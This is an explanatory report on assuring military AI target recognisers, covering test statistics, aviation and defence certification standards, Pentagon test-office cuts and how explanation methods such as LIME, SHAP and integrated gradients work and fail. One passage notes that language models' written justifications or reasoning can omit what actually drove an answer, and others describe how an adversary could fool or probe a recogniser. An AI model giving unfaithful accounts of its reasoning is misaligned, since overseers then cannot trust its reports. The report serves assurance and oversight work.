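Above all, the bound holds only for conditions like those in the trials. If 1% of the 30,000 trials took place at dusk, a unit that flew only at dusk could rely on just 300 of them, which support a failure rate below about 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10,000. To support 1 in 10,000 separately for each combination of three times of day, four kinds of terrain and two kinds of weather, the team would need 24 sets of 30,000 trials, or 720,000 in all.

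An enemy who discovers that the system mistakes a long load under a tarpaulin for a launcher can cause that error at will, so the average failure rate over ordinary traffic does not predict how often it will occur.

### Why some engineers want evidence about reasons

If the recogniser that learned to recognise sand were verified only on launchers standing on sand, 30,000 trials without an error would not reveal the fault. A few heat maps that highlighted the ground instead of the vehicle might reveal it in an afternoon. Evidence about a model's reasons is attractive because testers can sample only some conditions and want grounds for believing that the model will also work in others. A network that relies on the shape of a launch tube is more likely to work in a forest than one that relies on sand, even if the two have identical test scores.

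Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, make a general version of this argument. They hold that people can predict how a model will behave in unseen conditions only if they have identified the underlying mechanisms. They also warn that post-hoc explanations can give a false sense of understanding, and that researchers should validate explanations as rigorously as anything else. "Only" is too strong, since a crew can know that its recogniser fails at dusk without knowing why. In untested conditions, though, some idea of the mechanism may be the only basis for prediction.

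An explanation is more useful for finding a fault than for ruling one out. If a heat map suggests that the model relies on sand to recognise a launcher, engineers can photograph a launcher on grass and see whether the score drops sharply. If it does, the experiment has confirmed the fault, even if the heat map was imperfect. But if 500 heat maps all highlight the vehicle, the model might still rely on a feature of the vehicle peculiar to the training set, such as the paint used on that range. The heat maps might also be unfaithful to the model.

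A team may also be able to narrow the gap without explanations by arguing, under paragraph 208 of JSP 936, that the AI is no riskier than whatever it replaces. If human analysts mistake one truck in 200 for a launcher, the team would need only about 600 error-free trials to support a rate below that. The comparison is reasonable, but it requires a measured error rate for the analysts under the same conditions, which an army may not have. It also does not show that copies of a network all make the same mistake, while analysts tend to make different ones.

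### What civil aviation has worked out

Defence borrows much of its thinking on certification from civil aviation, where the two leading regulators have taken different views of explanation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with general guidance centred on "learning assurance", meaning planned activities to find and correct errors in a model's learning process so that the model meets its requirements and copes with new inputs. Applicants must document the whole path from the raw data to the delivered model. They must also quantify how well the model will generalise, which raises the same statistical difficulties as the truck trials.

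EASA treats explainability as a separate objective. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it distinguishes explanations for engineers and auditors, who need to trace a model's behaviour, from explanations for pilots and controllers, who need to use its output. The detail and timing of the information must suit the person receiving it. Heat maps are one acceptable technique, but an applicant may choose a more interpretable model instead. If the model's logic cannot be fully understood, EASA expects additional safety measures, so an unexplained model can still be acceptable. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) again lists transparency and explainability separately from AI assurance, and says the level of explanation depends on the use.

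The separation makes sense. Good test results don't help a pilot understand an unexpected recommendation, and a clear explanation doesn't establish an error rate.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has preferred to learn from individual projects. In one of them, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing a conventional algorithm that needed more computing power. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, an account of the training data and process, and test results, and the two agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the evidence did not include explanations of individual recommendations. The function also posed little risk, since it was at assurance level D and the pilot was free to ignore it. Because a conventional algorithm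 already existed, engineers could presumably work out the right answer for as many test cases as they liked. They could not do the same for a network that distinguishes trucks from launchers, because no conventional algorithm exists for that task.

The FAA has also told industry which properties of a finished model it wants evidence about. These include precision, expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs, but not reasons for outputs. In its roadmap for AI safety, the FAA does expect applicants to show that people can understand *or* oversee an AI system's decisions, so good supervision could substitute for explanation.

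Both regulators are helping to write a common standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and its European partner EUROCAE calls ED-324. The project grew out of SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which set out what a standard would need to accommodate machine learning. The standard adds a development process for the learned part of a system and connects that part to the existing standards for software and hardware. The first edition covers only assurance levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for the hardest cases, levels A and B. The FAA has complained that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model instead of on the finished model.

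ED-324 is also late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. By late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The page gave June 2027 for a supporting document and a set of use cases.

EASA's rules are unfinished too. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, was to carry the framework into the rules for each area of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). In June 2026 EASA released a third edition of its guidance for ten weeks of comment. EASA says this edition adds coverage of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and advanced automation that needs little or no human intervention.

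### The military regimes

Military authorities have their own standards, most of which predate the current generation of AI. In Britain, Defence Standard 00-056 governs the safety of defence systems and requires a safety case, which is an assurance case for safety. Under JSP 936, AI projects must comply where appropriate with this standard and with Defence Standard 00-055, which covers software safety, and must include the unique risks of AI in their safety cases. Because Defence Standard 00-056 leaves contractors considerable freedom over how to argue that a system is safe, an explanation could count as evidence if the contractor could show what it proved.

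The UK Ministry of Defence also recognises "assurance risk", the risk that the assurance process itself falls short because requirements are imprecise or the system is too complex. It concludes that this risk will be too great in some applications, and that teams must not use AI in them. That prohibition might apply if a contractor could not test the truck recogniser across its domain, even if the recogniser came with explanations.

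The American counterpart is MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's standard for system safety. It defines risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and probability. Probability is hard to estimate for software, so the standard ranks software by the severity of a mishap and how much control the software has, and prescribes more rigorous analysis and testing as either rises. The recogniser would rank higher inside a missile that attacks whatever scores above 0.85 than on a workstation where an analyst decides.

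Military aircraft must also meet airworthiness criteria, which American programmes select from the handbook MIL-HDBK-516. These criteria mainly concern whether an aircraft can fly safely. A network that helps a drone land would need evidence that it meets them. The truck recogniser on the same drone might need very little, because misclassifying every truck as a launcher would not endanger the aircraft.

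The Pentagon has also begun to write test guidance specifically for AI. In December 2024 it issued DoD Manual 5000.101 on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A few months later, staff at its AI office and partner organisations proposed a way to organise all the evidence. Their paper, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), recommends an assurance case for each system, with a plan for keeping that case valid while the system is in use. It acknowledges that testers may need more data than anyone can feasibly collect. It describes explainability as a way to control some risks, because explainability can help users avoid certain mishaps and help engineers diagnose failures. The framework is a proposal and doesn't bind programmes by itself.

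| Standard or guidance | What it governs | Status | Where an explanation could come in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defence Standard 00-056 (UK) | Safety of defence systems, through a safety case | JSP 936 applies the 2023 issue | As one piece of evidence in the safety case |
| MIL-STD-882 (US) | Hazards and their risks across a system's life | Kapusta and colleagues worked from edition E in 2025 | As a control on a hazard, if the programme can show that it works |
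| MIL-HDBK-516 (US) | Airworthiness of military aircraft | Edition C dates from 2014 | Mainly for models that affect safe flight |
| DoD Manual 5000.101 (US) | Operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems | Issued December 2024 | In trials with typical operators |
| Pentagon AI office's framework | Assurance cases for AI-enabled systems | Proposal of 2025 | As a control on some risks and an aid to diagnosis |
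| EASA guidance | Machine learning in civil aviation | Third edition out for comment from June 2026; specifications proposed November 2025 | As an objective of its own |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Development of machine-learning systems for aviation | Draft in late October 2026, due 31 December | As help with behaviour that designers find hard to interpret |

### An assurance case for the truck recogniser

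An assurance case begins with one claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. Suppose an army wants to use the recogniser on an analyst's workstation. The top claim could be that the recogniser, within its approved operational design domain, helps analysts find missile launchers without creating an unacceptable risk that someone attacks a civilian vehicle. The table divides this claim into eight smaller ones and marks those that an explanation could support.

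| Claim | Main evidence | Could an explanation support it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The team has identified the serious hazards | Hazard analysis, reports from similar systems | Partly. It could reveal a hazard that nobody had thought of, such as reliance on sand. |
| 2. The training data suit the operational design domain | Audit of sources, labels and coverage | Partly. It could point to a gap, but an audit must confirm the gap. |
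| 3. The model calls fewer than 1 truck in 10,000 a launcher | About 30,000 clean, independent trials | No |
| 4. The model relies on features of the vehicle, not the background | Experiments with altered images, and explanations across many images | Yes, if it is faithful to the model |
| 5. The system withholds its label outside the domain | Tests with rain, fog, unfamiliar vehicles and deliberate deception | No |
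| 6. The installed software behaves like the model the team tested | Comparison of outputs on the actual hardware | No |
| 7. Analysts catch wrong labels before anyone acts on them | Trials with analysts under realistic time pressure | Possibly, if the trials show that analysts do better with it |
| 8. Users will notice if performance declines | Monitoring, incident reports, regular retests | Partly. It can help to diagnose a decline, but other evidence has to detect it. |

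An explanation is central only to claim 4, and even there it shouldn't stand alone. An engineer could take pictures of launchers on sand, replace the sand with grass, and run them through the model again. If the average score dropped from 0.9 to 0.3, the engineer would know that the background mattered without using any explanation tool. The tool's contribution would be to suggest that the background was worth testing, which is valuable when there are hundreds of other things to test. (Edited pictures can introduce oddities of their own, so photographs of real launchers on grass would be better.)

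Without claim 4, the case could still justify using the recogniser in conditions close to those of the trials, but nothing else in the table could replace claim 3. A certifier with a limited budget should therefore usually fund more varied trials before explanations. The main exception is when further trials are impossible, for example because the army has access to only two examples of the enemy's launcher. Evidence about the reasons for the recogniser's labels might then be the best available, but it would justify only a narrower approval, with a person checking every label.

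An explanation would reach the analyst at claim 7. Its value there depends on how people use it, so accuracy tests on the model alone cannot measure it.

### The Pentagon's shrinking test office

Someone independent has to judge the evidence for claims like these. In the United States this is the job of the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees tests of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions before the forces receive them. In May 2025, less than six months after the manual on testing AI came out, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. According to the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he did so because an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of the best systems.

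The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its staffing table adds up to 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the starting figure as 126, so the exact size of the cut is uncertain. By January 2026, the office had lost about half its civilian positions if it started with 89, and nearly two-thirds if it started with 126. Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support.

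The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for years. The cuts do not account for the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts on a streamlined path for rapid fielding. AI projects that want to move quickly may well choose that path.

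GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise for some programmes. Staff singled out electronic warfare, the jamming and deception of sensors and communications. This gap matters when testing whether an enemy can fool a recogniser. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify a case of this happening.

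Hegseth has defended the wider policy of speed as a deliberate trade: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument deserves some weight, because troops who wait years for a useful system also run risks, but it is weaker for machine learning than for most equipment. A recogniser's worst faults may lie in conditions that nobody sampled, and if it is fielded without varied tests, troops will discover those faults in combat instead of testers finding them on the range.

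Outsiders can also now see less of the evidence. In August 2026 two members of Congress demanded to know why the office had taken its public reports off its website. A defence official said adversaries could use AI tools to compile profiles of American vulnerabilities from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the office withdrew whole reports instead of removing the sensitive details.

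The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate's draft defence bill would give this office the new task of ensuring that autonomous weapons and military AI work as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

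## How post-hoc explanations are computed

In the assurance case for the truck recogniser, explanations were most useful for the claim that the model relies on the vehicle and not on the background. The network stores no reasons that a tool could look up, so post-hoc tools run experiments on the finished model, or calculate how its output responds to its input, and then summarise the results. The methods test different things, so they can answer different questions about the same label.

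Suppose the truck's image contains two of the suspected cues, the hot engine ("heat") and the long load ("shape"). An engineer edits the image to remove one cue or both, and notes the model's score for "missile launcher" each time. These scores are invented:

| Cues left in the image | Score for "missile launcher" |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Heat alone | 0.4 |
| Shape alone | 0.5 |
| Both (the real image) | 0.9 |

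Heat adds 0.3 to the score if the shape cue is absent and 0.4 if it is present. Heat's contribution therefore has no single value, and a method needs a rule for choosing one.

### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier, since it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It imitates the model in the neighbourhood of one input with something much simpler. For an image, the steps are:

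1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called super-pixels.
2. Make several thousand copies and grey out a random selection of patches in each.
3. Run the original model on every copy and record the scores.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original image.
5. Fit a simple weighted sum of the patches to those scores, using only a few patches, and highlight the ones that raise the score.

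In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the recogniser and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit of ten patches. L measures how badly g imitates f:

L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The original image is x, and z is one of the altered copies. The list z′ has a 1 for each patch present in the copy and a 0 for each patch missing from it. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how fast the weight π falls as that distance grows.

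With two cues there are only four possible copies. If the real image has a weight of 1, the copies with one cue have 0.5 and the copy with neither has 0.2 (also invented), the best fit is:

g = 0.05 + 0.37 × heat + 0.47 × shape

Each cue counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The formula gives 0.89 for the real image, where the recogniser gives 0.9, and 0.05 for the image with neither cue, where the recogniser gives 0.1. It cannot match all four scores because the two cues together raise the recogniser's score by more than the sum of their separate effects, and the formula only adds separate effects.

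LIME thus identifies which patches keep the score up in images close to this one. It misses anything that patches cannot represent. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no selection of patches would explain. An infrared recogniser that responded to the picture's overall contrast would pose the same problem. They also acknowledge that a simple sum may not fit if the model's behaviour is too irregular near the image, and suggest measuring the misfit and showing it to the user.

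The user also has to choose the patches, the distance measure and σ. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the quantity to imitate is a choice too. A score always lies between 0 and 1, but a plain sum can fall outside that range. Fitting the network's raw totals avoids this mismatch, but the resulting numbers then describe changes in the totals, which are further from the model's final decision.

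### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they share out a payoff among players who earned it together. The procedure is to add the players one at a time, note how much the payoff rises as each one joins, and average over all possible orders. In an explanation, the cues are the players and the model's score is the payoff. The value for cue i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

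The sum runs over every group S of cues that leaves out i. There are n cues in all, |S| is the number of cues in S, and v(S) is the score with only those cues present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the n cues in which exactly the cues in S come before i.

The truck has two cues and therefore two orders, each with a share of one half:

heat = ½ × (0.4 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.35

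shape = ½ × (0.5 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.45

The values add up to 0.8, the difference between the score with both cues and the score with neither. By this measure, shape mattered more than heat.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this idea. They proved that, among explanations that express a score as a sum over features, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The sum must equal the model's output on the real input; a missing feature must be assigned zero; and the value assigned to a feature must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's formula for the truck fails the first condition because it gives 0.89 instead of 0.9.

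Kernel SHAP is LIME with different weights. It gives infinite weight to the complete image and to the image with every cue removed, so the fitted sum must equal the model's output for both. For the truck, the fitted sum is 0.1 + 0.35 × heat + 0.45 × shape, where 0.35 and 0.45 are the Shapley values of heat and shape.

The number of combinations to score doubles with every added feature, so two features require four scores and 20 require 1,048,576. Programs therefore usually estimate the values from a sample of the combinations.

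### What replaces a missing cue

The recogniser accepts only complete images, so a program that removes the load must fill those pixels with other values. SHAP averages over the values that the missing features might have taken. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways to choose these values: drawing them at random from the data, drawing only values that tend to accompany the features still present, or following a causal model of how the data arise. The second method requires a probability distribution that, according to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), is typically unknown, so programs have to approximate it.

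The truck shows how much can depend on this. Suppose the engineer produced the earlier scores by painting over the load with the temperature of the road. A colleague repeats the work but fills the same area with a blurred average of other vehicles. With this filling, heat alone scores 0.7 instead of 0.4. The blurred patch also appears in the image with neither cue, and suppose that image still scores 0.1. The remaining two images contain the real load, so their scores cannot change. The Shapley values become:

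heat = ½ × (0.7 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.50

shape = ½ × (0.5 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.30

Now heat matters more than shape, although the network is the same and still gives the real image 0.9. Both engineers did the arithmetic correctly, but they compared the real load with different alternatives, one with a bare stretch of road and the other with a vague vehicle-like blur. One report would lead the maker to collect pictures of trucks with long loads, and the other pictures of trucks with hot engines. A certifier who receives Shapley values without being told which filling was used can't tell which comparison they describe.

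Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the proof of uniqueness applies only once v(S) is fixed, and that different versions of v(S) give very different results. If the filling depends on the cues still present, a feature that the model ignores can receive credit because it tends to occur together with one that the model uses. That kind of filling is therefore a poor way to find out what the model would do if the load changed. It is better suited to measuring how much knowing the load helps a person predict the score.

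### Gradients

A gradient saliency map shows how strongly the model's output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compute it with back-propagation, the procedure that normally tells a training program how to adjust the weights. They leave the weights fixed and calculate slopes with respect to the pixels instead. For the truck, the brightness of the map at each pixel would be:

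M(pixel) = | ∂z(launcher) / ∂(pixel) |

As before, z(launcher) is the network's raw total for the label "launcher". The method is very fast because a single backward pass through the network produces the whole map. The vertical bars discard the sign, so a bright spot may mark a place where more heat would either raise or lower the total.

An input's slope also differs from its contribution to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function of one variable that rises steadily from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Suppose the variable x is the brightness of the truck's engine, and the output reaches 1 at x = 1. If the engine's brightness is 2, it could be slightly cooler without changing the output. The slope is therefore zero and the engine is dark on the map, although the output would have been 0 with a cold engine (x =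 0).

Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up slopes along a path. The program starts from a baseline image x′, often completely black, and brightens it in small steps until it becomes the real image x. The contribution of pixel i is:

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x(i) dα, for α from 0 to 1

F is the model's output and α is the fraction of the path already covered. In the engine example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this average by the total change in brightness, which is 2, gives 1, the whole rise in the output. The contributions of all pixels always add up to the difference between the output for the real image and the output for the baseline.

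The baseline raises the same problem as the filling did for SHAP. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes it as an uninformative input, such as a black image, for which the model's score is near zero. But in an infrared picture where black means cold, a black image still carries information because it shows an extremely cold scene. The formula also multiplies by the difference between pixel and baseline, so with a black baseline, a black pixel gets an attribution of exactly zero, even if the model depends heavily on a cold launch tube there.

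Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, which both have a baseline of 0 and have actual values of 1 and 3. If the first input is heat and the second is shape, integrated gradients give heat all the credit, because heat is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline to the actual values. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

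### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the result. In the example of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them that it would have lent to them at £45,000. The applicant learns what to change without learning how the model works. To find such a case, a program searches for an input x′ that is close to the real input x but has the desired score y′, by minimising:

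λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The function d measures distance. The program keeps raising λ, which increases the penalty for missing the desired score, until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

Suppose the recogniser is part of a weapon that engages anything scoring above 0.85. With the original filling, the truck would have scored 0.5 without the hot engine and 0.4 without the long load, so removing either would have prevented the attack. Both counterfactuals are correct, but a program that reports only the closest one will omit the other. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several, and they warn that a counterfactual that doesn't change a feature is not evidence that the feature was irrelevant.

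Which counterfactual is closest depends on how the distance d weights a few degrees of engine temperature against a few metres of load. Wachter and colleagues show this with a small network that predicts law students' grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For one student with a below-average prediction, they looked for the closest counterfactual with an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, it raised the student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to an absurd 8.4 and the exam score from 18.3 to 20.6. When they scaled each variable by its usual spread, the grade average rose only to 2.9 and the exam score rose to 34.1.

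Useful counterfactuals are harder to produce for images, because the smallest change that flips a label may be slight adjustments to thousands of pixels. The altered picture of the truck would look identical to the original to an operator. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation is essentially the one researchers use to fool image classifiers, and that counterfactuals for images need more research before anyone can rely on them. A useful program would have to vary things that people recognise, such as the length of the load, perhaps with a simulator. An enemy with access to the model could use the same search to learn how to disguise a launcher as a truck.

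### Training images

All of these methods explain a trained model without tracing its behaviour back to the training data. An engineer who wants to fix the fault may prefer to know which training images led to it. One method that takes little compute is to show the training images most similar to the truck, but those may not be the images that shaped the model's behaviour.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask what would have happened if one training image had been missing. Answering this directly would mean retraining the model once for every image in the set. Their method estimates the answer with calculus:

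I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

Here t is the truck image with its correct label, and z is a training image. L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is about an image, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the network's weights. The matrix H measures how sharply the average loss over the training set curves as those weights change. Removing z from a training set of n images would change the loss on the truck by about −I/n, so an image with a large positive I contributed to the model's mistake.

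A training image can make a model less likely to recognise a similar image. Koh and Liang show a handwritten 7 that had this effect on another 7. *RelatIF* (2020) points out that influence functions can also return training examples with a high loss, which are often unusual or misclassified. If a truck labelled "missile launcher" appeared at the top of the list of influential images, an engineer would welcome the find because the label is easy to correct, but an operator would probably just be confused.

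The formula assumes that training has found the single best set of weights. This is rarely true of a neural network, but Koh and Liang report that the estimates are still useful. The calculation also requires the weights and the training images, so a ministry cannot do this analysis itself if its contractor withholds either.

### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model explains its answer the same way it wrote the answer. It takes all the text so far, calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. When the staff officer asks why the convoy takes the northern road, the draft plan and the question become part of that text, and the model continues from there. It does not use a log of the computation that produced the plan, but some intermediate results from processing the plan feed into the new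 words, so the stated reason may be the true one.

A language model's explanation of its own plan is roughly a description of what a reasonable justification would look like, so it can leave out causes that nobody would put in a justification. For example, the model may have chosen the northern road because the officer's request mentioned it first. The officer could test this by requesting several plans with the roads in the original order and several with the order swapped. Most systems select words partly at random, so a single new plan would prove little. But if 18 of 20 plans used the northern road in the original order and only 4 of 20 did after the swap, the order clearly mattered. Like LIME, this test changes the input and observes the output, and it doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself.

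Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can affect the answer, whereas an explanation requested afterwards cannot. The written reasoning may still omit something that influenced the answer.

### Radar recognisers that relied on the grass

In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) at China's National University of Defense Technology used Shapley values to look for the kind of fault that the desert range might have caused in the truck recogniser. They studied networks that identify vehicles in images from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from radar echoes. The networks were trained on MSTAR, a widely used 1990s dataset with ten classes of target. Its training and test images show similar flat grassland, but the background differs slightly from one class to another.

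They divided each image into the target, its radar shadow and the surrounding clutter. Three regions can be kept or removed in only eight combinations, so sampling was unnecessary. They replaced removed regions with faint random noise that differed from all three regions, because zeros would hardly have changed the shadow, which is already dark.

In eight networks, the clutter received between 27% and 50% of the credit, and in four of them it received more than the target. The most accurate network identified 98.2% of the test images correctly, yet about half of the credit went to the clutter and only 27% to the target. The accuracy figure did not show this because the training and test images had the same link between background and class.

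The exact percentages depend on the noise that Li and colleagues chose as the filling. When they randomly varied the brightness of the clutter to break its link with the classes, the clutter's share fell, though the larger networks still relied on its texture. This supports their diagnosis, but the evidence isn't fully independent because they measured the fall with the same Shapley values. They also cite more direct evidence from earlier experiments, in which networks beat random guessing on pieces of MSTAR background with no target in them.

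Other researchers have used the measure to check whether a new training method worked. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) describes a method that makes radar recognisers less dependent on clutter. The clutter's Shapley share fell by an average of 25.4 percentage points, to below 10% in every network. *IRASNet* (2024) reports a similar check with SHAP values for individual pixels. In both cases, engineers analysed stored images and no operator was waiting for the result.

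### What an operator could have within seconds

Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain an output from a model made of 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes to explain a large neural network's output for one image. Hardware has become much faster since then, but the methods still differ in speed because they have to run the model different numbers of times. The times in the table assume, for illustration, that one run of the recogniser takes 10 milliseconds, computing one gradient takes 30 milliseconds, and the computer does them one after another.

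| Method | Work for one explanation | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient saliency | 1 gradient | 0.03 seconds |
| Exact Shapley values, 3 regions | 8 runs | 0.08 seconds |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 gradients | 0.6 to 9 seconds |
| LIME | 5,000 runs | 50 seconds |
| Counterfactual search | 10 searches of 500 gradients each | 2.5 minutes |
| Influence functions | A gradient for each of 100,000 training images, plus the estimate involving H | More than 50 minutes |
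| Exact Shapley values, 20 patches | 1,048,576 runs | About 2.9 hours |

A graphics processor can handle many images at once, which would shorten most of these times considerably. The small computer on a drone may have little capacity to spare, because it has to keep labelling new images while it explains an old one.

An operator with five seconds could therefore get a saliency map, a coarse division of credit among a few regions, or integrated gradients with a modest number of steps. LIME would fit if the program cut the 5,000 copies to 200, which would take two seconds. But with so few copies, the result would depend more on which patches the program happened to grey out, and a second run on the same truck might highlight different ones. The operator would also need time to look at the explanation.

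An engineer or investigator can wait for the slower methods and compare their results. They could do so months after a strike if the weapon's log kept the original image and somebody preserved the exact model version. To reproduce an explanation the operator saw at the time, they would also need its settings, including the filling or baseline and the random choices the program made.

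## Whether post-hoc explanations are faithful to the model

An investigator with the model, the image and every setting could reproduce the heat map an operator saw and still not know whether it showed what the model had responded to. The map might highlight the truck's long load every time, even though the model had responded to the ground. Since about 2018 researchers have built tests to catch such errors, and more recently they have proved theorems about when an explanation can be informative. The results are mostly discouraging for anyone who wants to rely on a single explanation, but rather more encouraging for engineers looking for faults.

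### Faithful, plausible and stable explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what determined the model's output, plausible if it looks right to the person reading it, and stable if it hardly changes when the input changes slightly. Neither plausibility nor stability establishes faithfulness, though people easily take them as signs of it. A program that always highlighted the middle of the image, without running the model, would be perfectly stable, and it would be plausible because the vehicle is usually there. An explanation that highlights sand looks wrong to an analyst, but it is faithful if the model learned to recognise sand. Stability can even count against an explanation, because a faithful one has to change when the model's behaviour changes abruptly between two nearly identical images.

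Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness. An engineer with an outline of the vehicle can calculate how much of a heat map falls inside it, but has no list of the network's true reasons to compare the map with. Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, a 2024 study from Sandia National Laboratories, argue that this calculation shouldn't count as a test of the explanation method, because a valid map may still surprise an expert. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (2025) points out that a map can faithfully reflect a classifier's logic and cover only part of the object. Some developers train networks to keep their heat maps on the target. The warning in the title of *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) applies to anyone buying such a network.

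Bauer and colleagues also describe a more direct measure, called faithfulness correlation. A program covers a group of pixels S, notes how far the score falls, and repeats this for many groups of the same size. It then correlates these falls with the importance that the explanation gave to the same pixels:

faithfulness = corr( Σ a(i) for i in S , f(x) − f(x with S covered) )

Here a(i) is the importance of pixel i and f is the model's score. Suppose a heat map of the truck divides the image into four patches, and an engineer covers them one at a time (the figures are invented):

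| Patch | Importance on the map | Fall in score when covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Load | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Engine | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cab | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Ground | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The map puts all the importance on the vehicle and looks excellent, but covering the ground lowers the score more than covering anything else. The correlation between the importance the map gives each region and the drop in score when that region is covered is −0.3.

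This measure has weaknesses of its own. The result depends on what the program covers the patches with, and Shapley values also depend on this choice. Doubling every importance value would leave the correlation unchanged, so even a perfect correlation doesn't limit how far the values can be from the true ones. A good average over hundreds of images can also hide a few maps that are badly wrong.

### Maps of a scrambled network

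Adebayo and colleagues published the best-known early test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They reasoned that if a saliency map depends on what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. They also compared maps from networks trained on images with shuffled labels with maps from properly trained networks.

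Some maps hardly changed, and Bauer and colleagues quote the conclusion that the maps from some widely used methods depend on neither the training data nor the network's weights. One of the methods that failed, guided backpropagation, produces crisp outlines of objects. An operator would probably find an outline of the truck convincing, but an ordinary edge detector could produce one without being trained to recognise launchers. Plain gradient maps passed, although they look much noisier.

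Passing the test shows only that a heat map depends on the network's weights, not that the bright pixels are the ones that mattered. The test is useful for screening because it takes little computation and doesn't require knowing what actually determined the network's output. A ministry could require a contractor to run it on the actual recogniser before anyone discusses what the heat maps mean.

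### Methods that disagree

If two methods that work differently give the same answer, that is some reason to believe it. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) measures how often explanation methods agree. One measure is the share of top features that two methods have in common. If LIME's top three patches for the truck are the load, the engine and the road, and SHAP's are the load, the cab and the shadow, the agreement is one in three. A stricter measure counts a shared feature only if both methods also give it the same rank.

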